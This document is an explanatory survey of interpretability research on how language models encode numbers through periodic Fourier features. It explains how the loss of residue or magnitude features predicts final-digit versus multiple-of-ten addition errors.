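# Fourier and helix representations of numbers in language models, and the addition errors they predict

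## How a language model adds two numbers in one step

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. Given "15 + 93 =", many of them produce 108 without writing out any steps, although nobody gave them a rule for addition. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, have traced part of this process. They found that the models represent numbers partly by features that repeat at regular intervals along the number line, as final digits do every ten numbers.

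*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses 15 + 93 as its running example to show how a model arrives at the right answer, 108. If a model gets the sum wrong, predicting from its internals whether it will answer 107 or 98 is a harder test of the same knowledge.

Running all 10,000 problems is enough to measure how well a model adds numbers below 100, and Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) did this with three models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. Knowing the mechanism becomes useful for inputs that nobody has run, but only if it lets us predict how the model fails on them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask more generally whether understanding how models work makes them any safer, and they list false confidence from partial understanding among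 the risks. Addition is a convenient test case because the correct answer is always known and a wrong answer is usually also a number, so the size of the error can be measured.

### Numbers as tokens

A language model reads and writes text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a string of digits. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has a single token for 347. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, splits numbers into single digits, so it reads 347 as the three tokens 3, 4 and 7.

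*Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) reports that Google's PaLM, the early Llama models and the Qwen family split numbers into digits, while newer Llama versions and the open GPT models have a token for every number of up to three digits. Longer tokens fit more text into the same number of steps, which *Tokenization counts* (2024) suggests is the likely reason GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use them. But when a number is too long for one token, the same token can stand for different amounts. *IGC* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B splits digits into threes from the left, so 1,234 becomes 123 and 4, and 12,345 becomes 123 and 45. The token 123 stands for 123 tens in the first number and 123 hundreds in the second.

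For short sums, the scheme matters most at the output. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, compare the two kinds of model on 347 + 231. Llama 3 produces 578 as one token, so it has to finish the whole sum in a single forward pass (one run of the input through all the layers of the network). Gemma 2 has to produce only the 5 and can leave the 7 and the 8 to later passes. On 15 + 93, a model with single-token numbers chooses once among candidates that include 98, 107 and 108. A digit-by-digit model that answers 98 makes its error at the first token, by writing 9 instead of 1. Most research on periodic features deals with single-token numbers, because the entire calculation then happens in one step.

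### From tokens to an answer

The models are transformers, the standard architecture for language models. Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a long list of numbers that the model learned in training (4,096 of them in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters). The embedding is the starting value of a vector at that token's position in the text. Every layer then adds something to the vector. This running total is the residual stream, and in the notation of Zhou and colleagues its value after layer ℓ is

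h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ).

Only attention moves information between positions, and only from earlier tokens to later ones. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel; GPT-J has 16 in each of its 28 layers. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. In GPT-J, it multiplies the position's vector of 4,096 values by a matrix to get 16,384 values, one for each "neuron", applies a fixed nonlinear function to each value, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to 4,096 values.

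Given "15 + 93 =", the model has to produce its answer at the last token, the equals sign. The vector there starts with no information about either number. Attention has to bring in the necessary information about 15 and 93, and by the last layer the vector has to contain enough to identify 108 as the answer.

The output matrix, written W^U, has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a row with that final vector is the token's score, called a logit. Softmax converts logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. For example, if the tokens 108, 98 and 107 had logits of 14, 13 and 11, then 108 would be about 2.7 times as probable as 98 and about 20 times as probable as 107. A program that always picks the most probable token would print 108.

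If something lowered the logit of 108 by two points and left the others unchanged, the program would print 98. On this view, an addition error occurs when a wrong number's logit exceeds the right number's. Predicting the error therefore requires knowing which wrong numbers have logits just below the right one's and what would put them ahead.

### Residues, periods and two types of error

The residue of a number mod T is the remainder when T divides it. The residue of 108 is 0 mod 2, 3 mod 5 and 8 mod 10, and the residue mod 10 of any whole number is its final digit. The residue of a sum depends only on the residues of the numbers being added, not on their size. For 15 + 93, the residues mod 10 are 5 and 3, so the sum has residue 8. Mod 5 they are 0 and 3, which give 3. Mod 2 they are 1 and 1, which add to 2, and 2 has residue 0.

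Together, these three results narrow the answer to numbers ending in 8, such as 98, 108 and 118. Choosing among them requires only a rough estimate of the answer's size. Knowing that it lies between 104 and 112 is enough to identify 108.

Waves can represent the same facts. A wave such as cos(2πn/T) has period T, so its value repeats whenever n grows by T. A wave of period 10 has the same value at 98 as at 108, and a step from 107 to 108 moves it 36 degrees around its cycle. The same step moves a wave of period 100 only 3.6 degrees, and going from 98 to 108 moves it 36 degrees. Waves with short periods (high frequencies) therefore separate neighbouring numbers well but give the same value to numbers that differ by a multiple of the period. Waves with long periods (low frequencies) represent a number's approximate size but barely separate neighbours.

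The two wrong answers to 15 + 93 differ in just this respect:

- **107 is a final-digit error**: a wrong answer close to the true sum, with the wrong last digit. Its residues mod 2, 5 and 10 are 1, 2 and 7, all of them wrong.
- **98 is a multiple-of-ten error**: a wrong answer with the right last digit, off by 10, 20, 100 or some other multiple of ten. All three residues are right, and so they would be for 118 or 208.

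If a model tracks residues and size separately, an answer of 107 suggests that the residues failed, and 98 suggests that the size failed. Some mistakes fit neither definition, such as 53, which has the wrong last digit and the wrong size, or a reply that is not a number. If wrong answers were scattered at random over the possible sums, from 0 to 198, about one in ten would have the right last digit. The share is far higher in the published errors on short additions.

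### Tools for reading and changing internal states

The **discrete Fourier transform** takes a list of vectors, one for each number from 0 to N − 1, and measures how strongly the list repeats at each period. For embeddings e(n), Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, compute

F(k) = (1/√N) · Σ e(n) · exp(−2πi·kn/N), summed over n from 0 to N − 1.

The squared length of F(k) is the power at period N/k, so with N = 1,000, F(100) gives the power at period 10. A peak that stands out from its neighbours is called a Fourier spike.

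A **linear probe** is a linear classifier or regression that researchers train to recover some property from the internal vectors of an already trained model. For example, Fu and colleagues train one to predict the residue of n from its embedding. If a probe succeeds, the information is present in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) treats this as one of the method's main weaknesses. A flexible enough probe can also memorise its training examples, which is one reason to keep probes linear.

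The **logit lens** multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the output matrix W^U. The resulting provisional logits show the answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer. Zhou and colleagues apply the same matrix to the output of a single attention or MLP layer to see which numbers that layer makes more likely. In early layers, the results often make no sense.

None of these three methods changes anything in the model. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, contrasts the logit lens, which reads an internal state, with methods that intervene on it. The simplest intervention is **ablation**, in which the researcher overwrites part of the internal state with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and observes what stops working. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly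 better justified, because zero has no special meaning for an internal state.

**Activation patching** copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. Kantamneni and Tegmark first run a "clean" problem, such as 15 + 93, and store the residual stream at the token 15. They then run a "corrupted" problem with a different first number, such as 42 + 93, once normally and once with the stored state in place of the one at the token 42. They measure how much the patch raises the logit of 108, the answer to the clean problem, and average the rise over 100 such pairs. If the average rise is large, the copied state contains the information about 15 that the model needs for the addition.

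Copying a clean state into a corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore an answer. Copying a corrupted state into a clean run tests whether the clean state is necessary, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can disagree. If an answer depends on two components together, damaging either one spoils the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Some networks also have backup components that partly take over when a main component fails, so intervening on the main component understates its normal contribution. A patching result holds only for the kind of prompts used in the test.

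Researchers often use probes to find candidate representations and then interventions to test them. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the sums in addition problems, changed the model's internal state along the directions the probes found, and checked whether the outputs changed accordingly.

To reduce noise, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran their patching experiments only on problems that the model answers correctly. The experiments therefore show how the model behaves when it adds correctly. Using them to predict its errors is an extrapolation, and only a comparison with its actual mistakes can show whether the extrapolation is sound.

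### The models and the setting

Most of the evidence comes from small open models, because researchers need to read and change a model's internal states. The table lists five studied by Zhou and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark, and Baeumel and colleagues. The accuracies come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. GPT-2-XL had extra training on addition problems, and Gemma 2 was tested on problems in which no column of digits summed to ten or more.

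| Model | Parameters | Numbers with a token of their own | Addition test | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 1.5 billion | 0–520 | two numbers up to 260 | 99.74% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 0–361 | two numbers up to 99 | 80.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0–557 | two numbers up to 99 | 77.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 0–999 | two numbers up to 99 | 98.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 billion | 0–9 | two three-digit numbers | 98.5% |

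In all of these tests the model answers directly, without written working or a calculator. Kantamneni and Tegmark begin their prompts for GPT-J and Pythia with the instruction "Output ONLY a number." A model that first writes out the columns of a sum, or uses a calculator, goes through a different process and can fail in different ways. Outsiders can examine only the answers of closed models such as GPT-4, so they can tell at most whether the mistakes look like those a periodic mechanism would produce.

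## Periodic features in number representations

Take a model's embeddings of the numbers 0 to N − 1 in order, as the rows of a table, and choose a direction v in the embedding space. The dot product v·e(n) then gives one value per number. The direction is a Fourier feature with period T if these values follow a wave,

v·e(n) ≈ a · cos(2πn/T + φ) + c,

for some constants a, φ and c. Two such directions, a quarter of a cycle apart, arrange the numbers around a circle.

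Researchers don't know the right directions in advance, so they start from the spectrum of the whole embedding table. Zhou and colleagues applied the discrete Fourier transform to the 521 embeddings for 0 to 520 in their GPT-2-XL, and four short periods stood out: 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Other pretrained models had similar spectra over the same range.

On whole numbers, a wave with a period of 2.5 advances 144 degrees at each step and is back where it started after five steps, so its value depends only on the residue mod 5. The value of the wave with a period of 5 also depends only on the residue mod 5, but that wave advances 72 degrees at each step. All four periods fit into 10 a whole number of times, so each of the four waves has the same value at 8, 98 and 108.

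GPT-2-XL got these peaks from pretraining on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network from random initial weights on addition problems alone, its embeddings had no peaks at short periods.

### A spike does not make a residue readable

Three claims about period 10 need separate evidence: that the spectrum has a spike there, that a linear probe can read a number's final digit (its residue mod 10) from the embedding, and that the model uses this digit when it computes a sum. Only interventions on the model can establish the third claim. Fu and colleagues studied the difference between having a spike and having a readable residue.

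Every pretrained system examined had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the Fourier spectrum of its number representations. These systems included transformers from GPT-2 to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, and language models with other architectures, such as Mamba. GloVe and FastText, two older methods that assign each word a fixed vector, also produced the spikes. So did a list of how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in a training corpus. Writers presumably favour round numbers, so 50 and 100 occur more often than 47 and 103, and a count that rises at every tenth number has spikes in its spectrum.

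To compare architectures fairly, Fu and colleagues trained several small models, most with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. One was a transformer. Another was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries an internal state forward. They scored their linear probes for n mod T with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T),

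which is 0 for guessing and 100% for a perfect probe, whatever the value of T.

The transformer's probes scored a κ of 96 for mod 2 and 85 for mod 10. A κ of 85 for mod 10 means that the probe predicted the final digit correctly for about 87% of the numbers, compared with 10% for guessing. The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, yet its probes stayed at chance for every modulus. Probes on the list of token counts also performed at chance.

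Embeddings can contain information that a linear probe does not fully recover. The transformer's κ for mod 5 was only 63.5, although a number's final digit determines its residue mod 5. Reducing the mod-10 probe's answers mod 5 would give a κ of at least 84. A five-way linear probe has to put numbers ending in 3 and numbers ending in 8 into one class, which is difficult if their embeddings lie far apart.

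Fu and colleagues criticise earlier work, including that of Zhou and colleagues, for inferring modular structure from spectra alone. Linear probes are a better test, and they support the same conclusion for GPT-2-XL, reaching a κ above 98 for mod 2, 5 and 10 on its original embeddings. The same is true of all eight pretrained models they probed, which range from 124 million to 671 billion parameters. Probes recover residues less consistently when the modulus is unrelated to the decimal system. For mod 3, GPT-2-XL is at chance and Llama 3 8B reaches 99.8, while for mod 7, Llama 3 8B is at chance and DeepSeek-V3 reaches 84.4.

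### Why power is not enough

The dissociation has a mathematical explanation. Suppose we group the numbers by their residue mod T and average the embeddings in each group. Fu and colleagues show that Φ_T/N equals the variance of these group averages, where Φ_T is the total power at period T and its harmonics (T/2, T/3 and so on). The power therefore measures how far apart the averages are, but not how widely the members of each group scatter around their average.

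Their Theorem 1 shows that if Φ_T is zero, the averages all coincide and a linear probe can do no better than chance. It also shows that a large Φ_T does not guarantee that a probe will do better. For any value of Φ_T and any margin, however small, there is a set of embeddings with that much power on which no linear classifier beats chance by more than that margin.

The half about zero power needs a qualification, because its proof covers only probes that rely on differences between averages. Suppose that 0, 2 and 4 have the one-dimensional embeddings −1, −1 and 2, while 1, 3 and 5 are all at 0. Both groups average zero and the power at period 2 is zero, but a cut at −0.5 sorts five of the six numbers correctly. The argument about spikes depends on the other half, which the theorem's authors prove with a toy embedding that has a single dimension:

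e(n) = A·r + B·m,

where r is the residue of n mod T and m counts how many whole times T fits into n. For T = 5, the number 17 has r = 2 and m = 3. A sets the spacing between residues, and B sets how much the embedding grows with size.

When A = 1 and B = 0.01, the numbers 2, 7, 12, 17 and 22 map to 2.00, 2.01, 2.02, 2.03 and 2.04. Among the numbers 0 to 24, those with residue 3 modulo 5 map to values from 3.00 to 3.04. Cuts at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 sort all 25 numbers correctly by residue.

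With B = 10, the same five numbers sit at 2, 12, 22, 32 and 42, and those with residue 3 sit at 3, 13, 23, 33 and 43. The residues along the line now repeat in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. With five classes, a linear classifier can divide a line into at most five stretches, each with one label, so it can classify at most 9 of the 25 numbers correctly, compared with 5 for guessing. For 1,000 numbers and T = 10, the maximum is 10.9%, compared with 10% for guessing.

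The group averages are 0.02, 1.02, 2.02, 3.02 and 4.02 in one case and 20, 21, 22, 23 and 24 in the other. They are equally far apart, so the power Φ_5 is 50 in both cases.

A spectrum can have power at a period without having a spike there, because a spike has to stand out from its neighbours. With B = 10, the growth with size adds a lot of power at other periods, about 108 at the neighbouring period of 6.25 compared with 18 at period 5, so a plot of the spectrum would show no spike at 5. The theorem therefore shows that a period can have power without being readable, but the LSTM, whose spikes are plainly visible, is needed to show that this can also happen when there is a spike.

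In the LSTM, numbers with the same final digit differ from one another far more in some directions than in others, and these differences obscure the period-10 signal. One measure of this is the highest ratio, in any direction, of variance between final-digit groups to variance within them, which is about a hundredth as large in the LSTM as in the transformer. The spectrum can't show this because it sums power over all directions.

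The cause seems to be architectural. Cutting the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference, but adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, raised κ from chance to 85 for mod 2 and 39 for mod 10.

### Where readable residues come from

Fu and colleagues next kept the transformer fixed and removed particular kinds of information from its training. The table gives the resulting κ for mod 10.

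| Change in training | Information left to the model | κ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | Text and some other numbers | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | Medium-range context | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers visible together | Text and one other number | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | Short-range context | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | Very short context | 47.4 |
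| One number visible at a time | Text around each number | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | One neighbouring token | 40.6 |
| Number sequences swapped in from other documents | Order of numbers, without their text | 28.8 |
| Every number redrawn at random | How often each number occurs | about 0 |

The spectrum hardly changed in any of these conditions. Token frequencies are enough to produce the spikes, even in a model trained on text whose numbers had been shuffled. Readable residues depend on the context in which numbers appear. The surrounding text and the other numbers nearby both contribute, and neither fully accounts for the residues alone.

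The optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training, also matters. The transformer reached 85.4 with Muon and 72.1 with the more common AdamW. For Mamba-2, a non-transformer model, AdamW did slightly better.

Some evidence suggests that these differences affect arithmetic. Fu and colleagues took the model with unaltered training and the one with randomly redrawn numbers, and trained both further on six-digit and nine-digit addition. The unaltered model learned much faster. However, the redrawing also removed everything else that text can teach about numbers, including which ones are large, so the periodic features may not explain the faster learning.

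Models can also learn readable residues from addition alone, but only if the numbers span several tokens. With three-digit tokens, a nine-digit sum has three output tokens, and each is the sum of two input tokens plus any carry, reduced mod 1,000. Since 1,000 is 2³ · 5³, a network must get the residues mod 2, 5 and 10 right to solve this task. Transformers trained from scratch on such sums developed sharp spikes, and probes read their residues almost perfectly. When every sum fitted into one token, no sum was reduced mod 1,000, and the probes stayed near chance. This is consistent with the missing peaks in Zhou and colleagues' GPT-2-XL, which was trained from scratch on single-token sums.

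The periods depend on the base in which numbers are written. In base 15, training on six-digit additions made residues mod 3, 5 and 15 readable. In base 16, it produced peaks at arbitrary frequencies and no readable residues. Fu and colleagues attribute this to 16, unlike 10 and 15, not being a product of two smaller numbers without a common factor.

### Decoding the exact number

The final digit alone doesn't determine whether an embedding represents 98, 108 or 118. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a probe can recover the exact value. Earlier linear probes had recovered it poorly, which suggested that the embeddings were imprecise.

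An ordinary classifier doesn't suit the task. Each model has only one embedding for 42, so if the researchers hold it back for testing, the classifier has never seen an example of the class "42". Their solution was to give the probe a fixed code for every number from 0 to 999, made of sines and cosines at many frequencies. The probe is

f(x) = (W_out S)ᵀ (W_in x),

where x is an embedding and S contains the codes. Training adjusts two matrices: W_in maps the embedding into a space of 100 dimensions, and W_out maps the codes into the same space. The probe's answer is the number whose code has the largest dot product with the mapped embedding. If W_in and W_out capture a general relation between embeddings and waves, the method also works for numbers held out of training.

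Kadlčík and colleagues applied the probe to models with 1 to 72 billion parameters from three families: Llama 3, Microsoft's Phi 4 and the Allen Institute for AI's fully open OLMo 2. They split the numbers into 20 parts and tested each part in turn, with the probe always choosing among all 1,000 candidates. Accuracy was close to perfect for nearly every model. In the smallest Llama 3 model, the probe failed only on 0, 4, 977 and 999.

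Two comparisons support this. Accuracy fell to zero when the researchers replaced the embeddings with random vectors or shuffled them among the numbers, so the probe could not simply fit any set of vectors. The sinusoidal probe also beat a linear regression, a regression on a logarithmic scale, and a probe of the same design that used binary numerals as its codes. The binary comparison is the most informative because the two probes differ only in the code.

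If the embeddings of 15 and 93 are this precise, a model that answers 98 for their sum has probably lost the information after the embedding step. Badly encoded inputs account for some errors, but their share varies widely between models.

### The OLMo 2 32B exception

Unlike the other models, OLMo 2 32B has embeddings with little wave-like regularity, and the sinusoidal probe performs poorly on them. It still adds more accurately than the smaller OLMo 2 models, whose embeddings are more regular. Kadlčík and colleagues tested additions of two numbers below 500, with no worked examples in the prompt. OLMo 2 32B got 0.05% of them wrong, compared with 0.21% for the 13B model, 1.12% for the 7B model and 22.21% for the 1B model.

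Tokenization is an unlikely explanation. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers' report, describes a single tokenizer for OLMo 2, with a vocabulary taken from OpenAI's vocabulary for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Size doesn't explain it either, because Llama 3 70B shows regular waves and DeepSeek-V3 has readable residues.

The exception, OLMo 2 32B, could still have some periodic features. The spectrum that Kadlčík and colleagues plot for it has a noisy background, in which the frequencies that are weak in other models are noticeably stronger. Their probe assumes a sinusoidal code, so its failure rules out a clean code of that kind but doesn't show how the model represents numbers instead. Fu and colleagues did not include OLMo 2 32B among their eight models, so their results don't show whether a linear probe could read its final digits.

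Even so, the result limits what we can infer from embeddings. A model can add accurately without a regular sinusoidal embedding table, and there is no clear basis for predicting this model's errors from one.

### Agreement across models and layers

Much of the same team later claimed that number representations are nearly universal across language models. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) compares the number embeddings of eight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families in two ways.

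The first comparison used representational similarity analysis, which measures how similar each pair of items is within each of two models, then checks whether the two patterns of similarity match. The dimensions of the two models don't need to be aligned. For every pair of models, the patterns matched better for numbers than for 1,000 randomly chosen tokens that all the vocabularies share. The Phi models matched the others less well.

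In the other comparison, Štefánik and colleagues listed the k strongest frequencies in each model's spectrum. For each pair of models, they divided the number of frequencies on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of 63 with 60 entries in common would score 60/66, or about 0.91. At k = 63, every pair scored exactly 1.

That perfect score partly reflects how they chose k. They tried every value, and 63 was the highest at which all the models agreed completely. That is still striking, since 1,000 embeddings have about 500 distinct frequencies and the random tokens showed nothing comparable. But spectra are the kind of evidence that Fu and colleagues warn about. If how often number tokens appear in ordinary text is enough to produce the main spikes, models trained on similar text will share those spikes whether or not they share a usable code.

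Probes of the models' internal states provide stronger evidence. Štefánik and colleagues noticed that the earlier probe did not strictly require a sinusoidal structure, because W_out could mix the waves freely. Their replacement limits each of the probe's internal dimensions to one sine wave with a learned frequency, phase and amplitude. They tested it on the internal states of six models as the models processed numbers in recipes, medical codes, dated documents and mathematical problems. Both sinusoidal probes recovered numbers they had not been trained on with more than 80% accuracy in all but two of the summarised cases, and with more than 90% in most. The weak results came mainly from the first and last layers.

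A probe fitted to one layer of a small Llama model also worked on most other layers, again except the first and last. In all six models, probes trained on all layers but one reached nearly 100% accuracy on the missing layer if it was an intermediate one. Part of this consistency comes from the residual stream, which carries content forward from earlier layers. Probes trained on ordinary prose also worked on artificial arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on the artificial prompts did not work on prose.

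These findings are consistent with the OLMo exception because Štefánik and colleagues left out models with more than 30 billion parameters for lack of hardware. OLMo 2 32B, which is known to break the sinusoidal pattern in its embeddings, falls just above that limit. Their description of the pattern as "almost perfectly universal" therefore applies only to small and medium models from three families, including OLMo.

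Their results on layers suggest one way to reconcile the two findings. In several of the models, the middle layers represent numbers with a few strong waves, while the first and last layers spread the information over many. OLMo 2 32B could have an irregular embedding table and still build regular waves a few layers later, so that it would be an exception only in how numbers enter the model. Running the same probes on its middle layers would test this. If the probes failed there too, OLMo 2 32B would be adding almost perfectly by some other means.

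## Separate components for size and for final digit

Zhou and colleagues claim that a model turns the periodic embeddings of two numbers into their sum by adding two kinds of contribution to the residual stream. **Approximation** raises the logits of all numbers close to the sum. **Classification** raises the logits of all numbers that share a residue with the sum. For 15 + 93, these could be all even numbers or all numbers ending in 8, and only 108 gets the full boost from both approximation and classification.

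Most of the evidence comes from a 48-layer GPT-2-XL model that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) on addition. They wrote about 34,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 260, each phrased in one of five ways, such as "Put together 15 and 93." They held back 3,420 problems for testing, and the model got about nine wrong.

### How the answer 108 emerges

The logit lens shows the answer forming gradually. Between layers 20 and 30, the model's provisional answers are rarely right but often within 10 of the correct sum. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the model computes sums instead of recalling them, since a recalled fact tends to appear at one layer. The high accuracy on held-out problems is stronger evidence for this.

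Each layer's logits show what it contributes. For 15 + 93, the MLP at layer 33 raises the logits of even numbers. The attention layer at 40 favours numbers with the right residues mod 5 and mod 10, and the MLP at layer 45 also favours numbers with the right residue mod 10. Most MLP layers also give extra weight to numbers near the answer, 108, while nearly all the attention layers show a periodic pattern.

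A Fourier transform of these logits makes the comparison more precise. The logits form a list of 521 values, one for each number from 0 to 520, and component k of the transform is a wave with period 520/k. The average transform over the test problems has peaks near periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 for the late layers of both kinds, but strong long-period waves only for the MLP outputs.

The fast peaks alone are weak evidence, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embeddings and its output, and a matrix with periodic columns turns almost any vector into periodic logits. The positions of the peaks are stronger evidence. In attention layer 40, each wave peaks at numbers congruent to 108 modulo its period. The shared matrix also can't explain why attention lacks the slow waves, because the outputs of both attention and MLP layers pass through it.

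The sum of just the five strongest waves in the final logits peaks at 108. Slow waves could hardly produce this result alone, because a wave with period 520 that peaks at 108 is only 0.007% lower at 107, and the model would have to set its phase extremely precisely to separate the two. The fast waves separate neighbouring numbers, so the slow waves only have to peak near the answer.

Zhou and colleagues found similar periodic structure when they wrote the problems with the plus sign after both numbers. They also found it in GPT-J and in Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters. They gave these two models four worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning them.

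### Removing a band of frequencies

To test whether the model needs these waves, Zhou and colleagues built a filter that deletes chosen frequencies from a layer's output and changes the output as little as possible otherwise. Let x be the output of an MLP or attention layer. Its logits are W^U x, and the strengths of the waves in those logits are F W^U x, where the rows of F are sine and cosine waves. Let B be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every wave to delete and a 0 for every wave to keep. The filter replaces x with the vector y that solves

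minimise ‖x − y‖² subject to B F W^U y = 0.

Every unwanted wave imposes a linear condition on y, so the solution is a projection: y is the closest point to x in the space where all the conditions hold. Suppose x had only two entries, (3, 1), and the strength of the unwanted wave were the first entry minus the second. The filter would return (2, 2), the nearest vector for which that difference is zero. In general,

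y = N Nᵀ x,

where the columns of N are perpendicular unit vectors that span the allowed space.

Zhou and colleagues set the boundary between low and high frequencies at component 50, which has a period of 10.4. The main residue waves, with periods of 10 and below, therefore count as high-frequency, while waves with periods of 20, 50 or 100 count as low-frequency. The intact model has an accuracy of 99.7%, and the table gives the accuracy after each cut.

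| Frequencies removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (periods above 10.4) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| High (periods up to 10.4) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Removing low frequencies does far more damage in the MLPs than in attention, and the reverse holds for high frequencies. The number of dimensions removed does not explain this. Each frequency has a sine and a cosine part, so removing the 49 low frequencies takes away at most 98 of the 1,600 dimensions in GPT-2-XL's residual stream, while removing the 211 high frequencies takes away up to about 420. Yet in the MLPs, removing the low frequencies lowers accuracy by 64 percentage points, and removing the high frequencies lowers it by less than 2.

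The last column shows that the division of labour is incomplete. Removing low frequencies from attention lowers accuracy by only 0.6 points in an otherwise intact model, but by 30 points if they have also been removed from the MLPs. Removing high frequencies from the MLPs lowers accuracy by 1.6 points if attention is intact, but by 51 points if they have also been removed from attention. Each kind of layer can evidently do part of the other's work, much like the backup components that Heimersheim and Nanda warn about. In their June 2024 preprint, Zhou and colleagues attributed approximation to the MLPs alone, but in the published version they acknowledge a contribution from attention. They also correct a sentence in the preprint that had swapped the roles of high and low frequencies.

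A stricter version of the filter deletes every wave except one. With only the period-2 wave left, the model's answers had the correct parity in 99.59% of cases. With only the period-520 wave left, the model gave the exact sum about 3.5% of the time, but its answers formed a bell curve around the correct value, so this wave holds a usable estimate of the sum's size.

### The errors that each cut produces

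The two damaging cuts produced very different errors. Without low frequencies in the MLPs, the model got about 2,200 test problems wrong, each by a multiple of ten, such as 10, 50 or 100.

Without high frequencies in attention, the model made about 740 errors. Each wrong answer was off by less than 6, so its final digit was always wrong. The model still got the approximate size right but was less able to choose among neighbouring numbers.

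The waves that remain after each cut explain these results. If the fast waves give the correct final digit but the slow waves are too weak to distinguish between numbers ending in that digit, the model can be wrong only by a multiple of ten. If the slow waves are intact but the fast ones are weakened, the model may instead choose a number close to the sum.

### A model that only approximates

Zhou and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2-XL from scratch on the addition problems. It reached 94.4% accuracy after 500 passes through the training data, whereas the pretrained model reached 99.7% after 50. In the model trained from scratch, neither the embeddings nor the logits from the layers had peaks at short periods, and a single MLP layer, layer 40, determined the final answers.

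This network got about 190 test problems wrong, but every answer was within 2 of the correct sum, so none was off by a multiple of ten. It had learned to estimate sums up to 520 very accurately, but it had no equivalent of the residue waves to determine the last digit.

The filtered model's residue features are damaged, and the network trained from scratch never learned them. Both give answers of about the right size with the wrong final digit. In models of this kind, a final-digit error is therefore a sign that residue features are missing or broken.

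A network without ordinary residue features may still get the last digit right in another way. Fu and colleagues trained smaller transformers from scratch on single-token sums up to 999, using two optimizers and two random seeds for each. With Muon, the embeddings developed waves with periods unrelated to the decimal system. With AdamW, one run never learned to solve problems outside its training data, while the other suddenly did, even without readable residues. What a network learns from single-token addition evidently varies from run to run, so one network trained from scratch can't show how all of them fail.

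### What pretrained embeddings contribute

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, from scratch on the addition problems. It got only 54% of the test problems right. They then trained it again from random weights, except for the embeddings, which they copied from the pretrained model and kept fixed. Accuracy rose to 100% with each of five random seeds, and the network learned much faster.

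The rest of the network had no pretraining, so it must have learned to use the embeddings from the addition problems alone. With the pretrained embeddings, the outputs of most of its attention and MLP layers also showed periodic patterns. These patterns are less informative than the accuracy, because freezing the embeddings in GPT-2 would normally freeze the output matrix too, and a periodic output matrix produces such patterns almost automatically.

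The experiment shows that pretrained embeddings are enough to raise the small network's accuracy, but not which of their properties is responsible. The embeddings encode size as well as residues. When Zhou and colleagues grouped GPT-2's number embeddings by similarity, the groups reflected both magnitude and whether a number was a multiple of ten. A cleaner test would remove only the periodic part of the embeddings before freezing them. If accuracy then fell back to around 54% and the new errors were small, the residue features would be the likely cause of the improvement. If accuracy stayed near 100%, the network would be relying on something else that pretraining supplies.

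### Residues computed by MLPs

The link between attention and residues in GPT-2-XL does not hold for every model. In Llama 3.1 8B, Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in MLP layer 18 that compute much of the sum. They make up about 0.2% of the layer's neurons and fall into groups that respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes its result along directions perpendicular to those of the other groups. Within a group, the neurons' contributions add up to a vector whose angle gives the sum modulo the group's period.

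Setting these 28 neurons to zero reduced the model's accuracy on sums of numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in that MLP layer to zero reduced it only to 86%, and most of the new errors were on problems where both numbers were large. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their selection missed some neurons with long periods.

Llama thus also has separate components for size and residues, but they are groups of neurons within one MLP layer. Knowing which periods have failed is more useful for predicting errors than knowing whether the failure is in attention or in an MLP.

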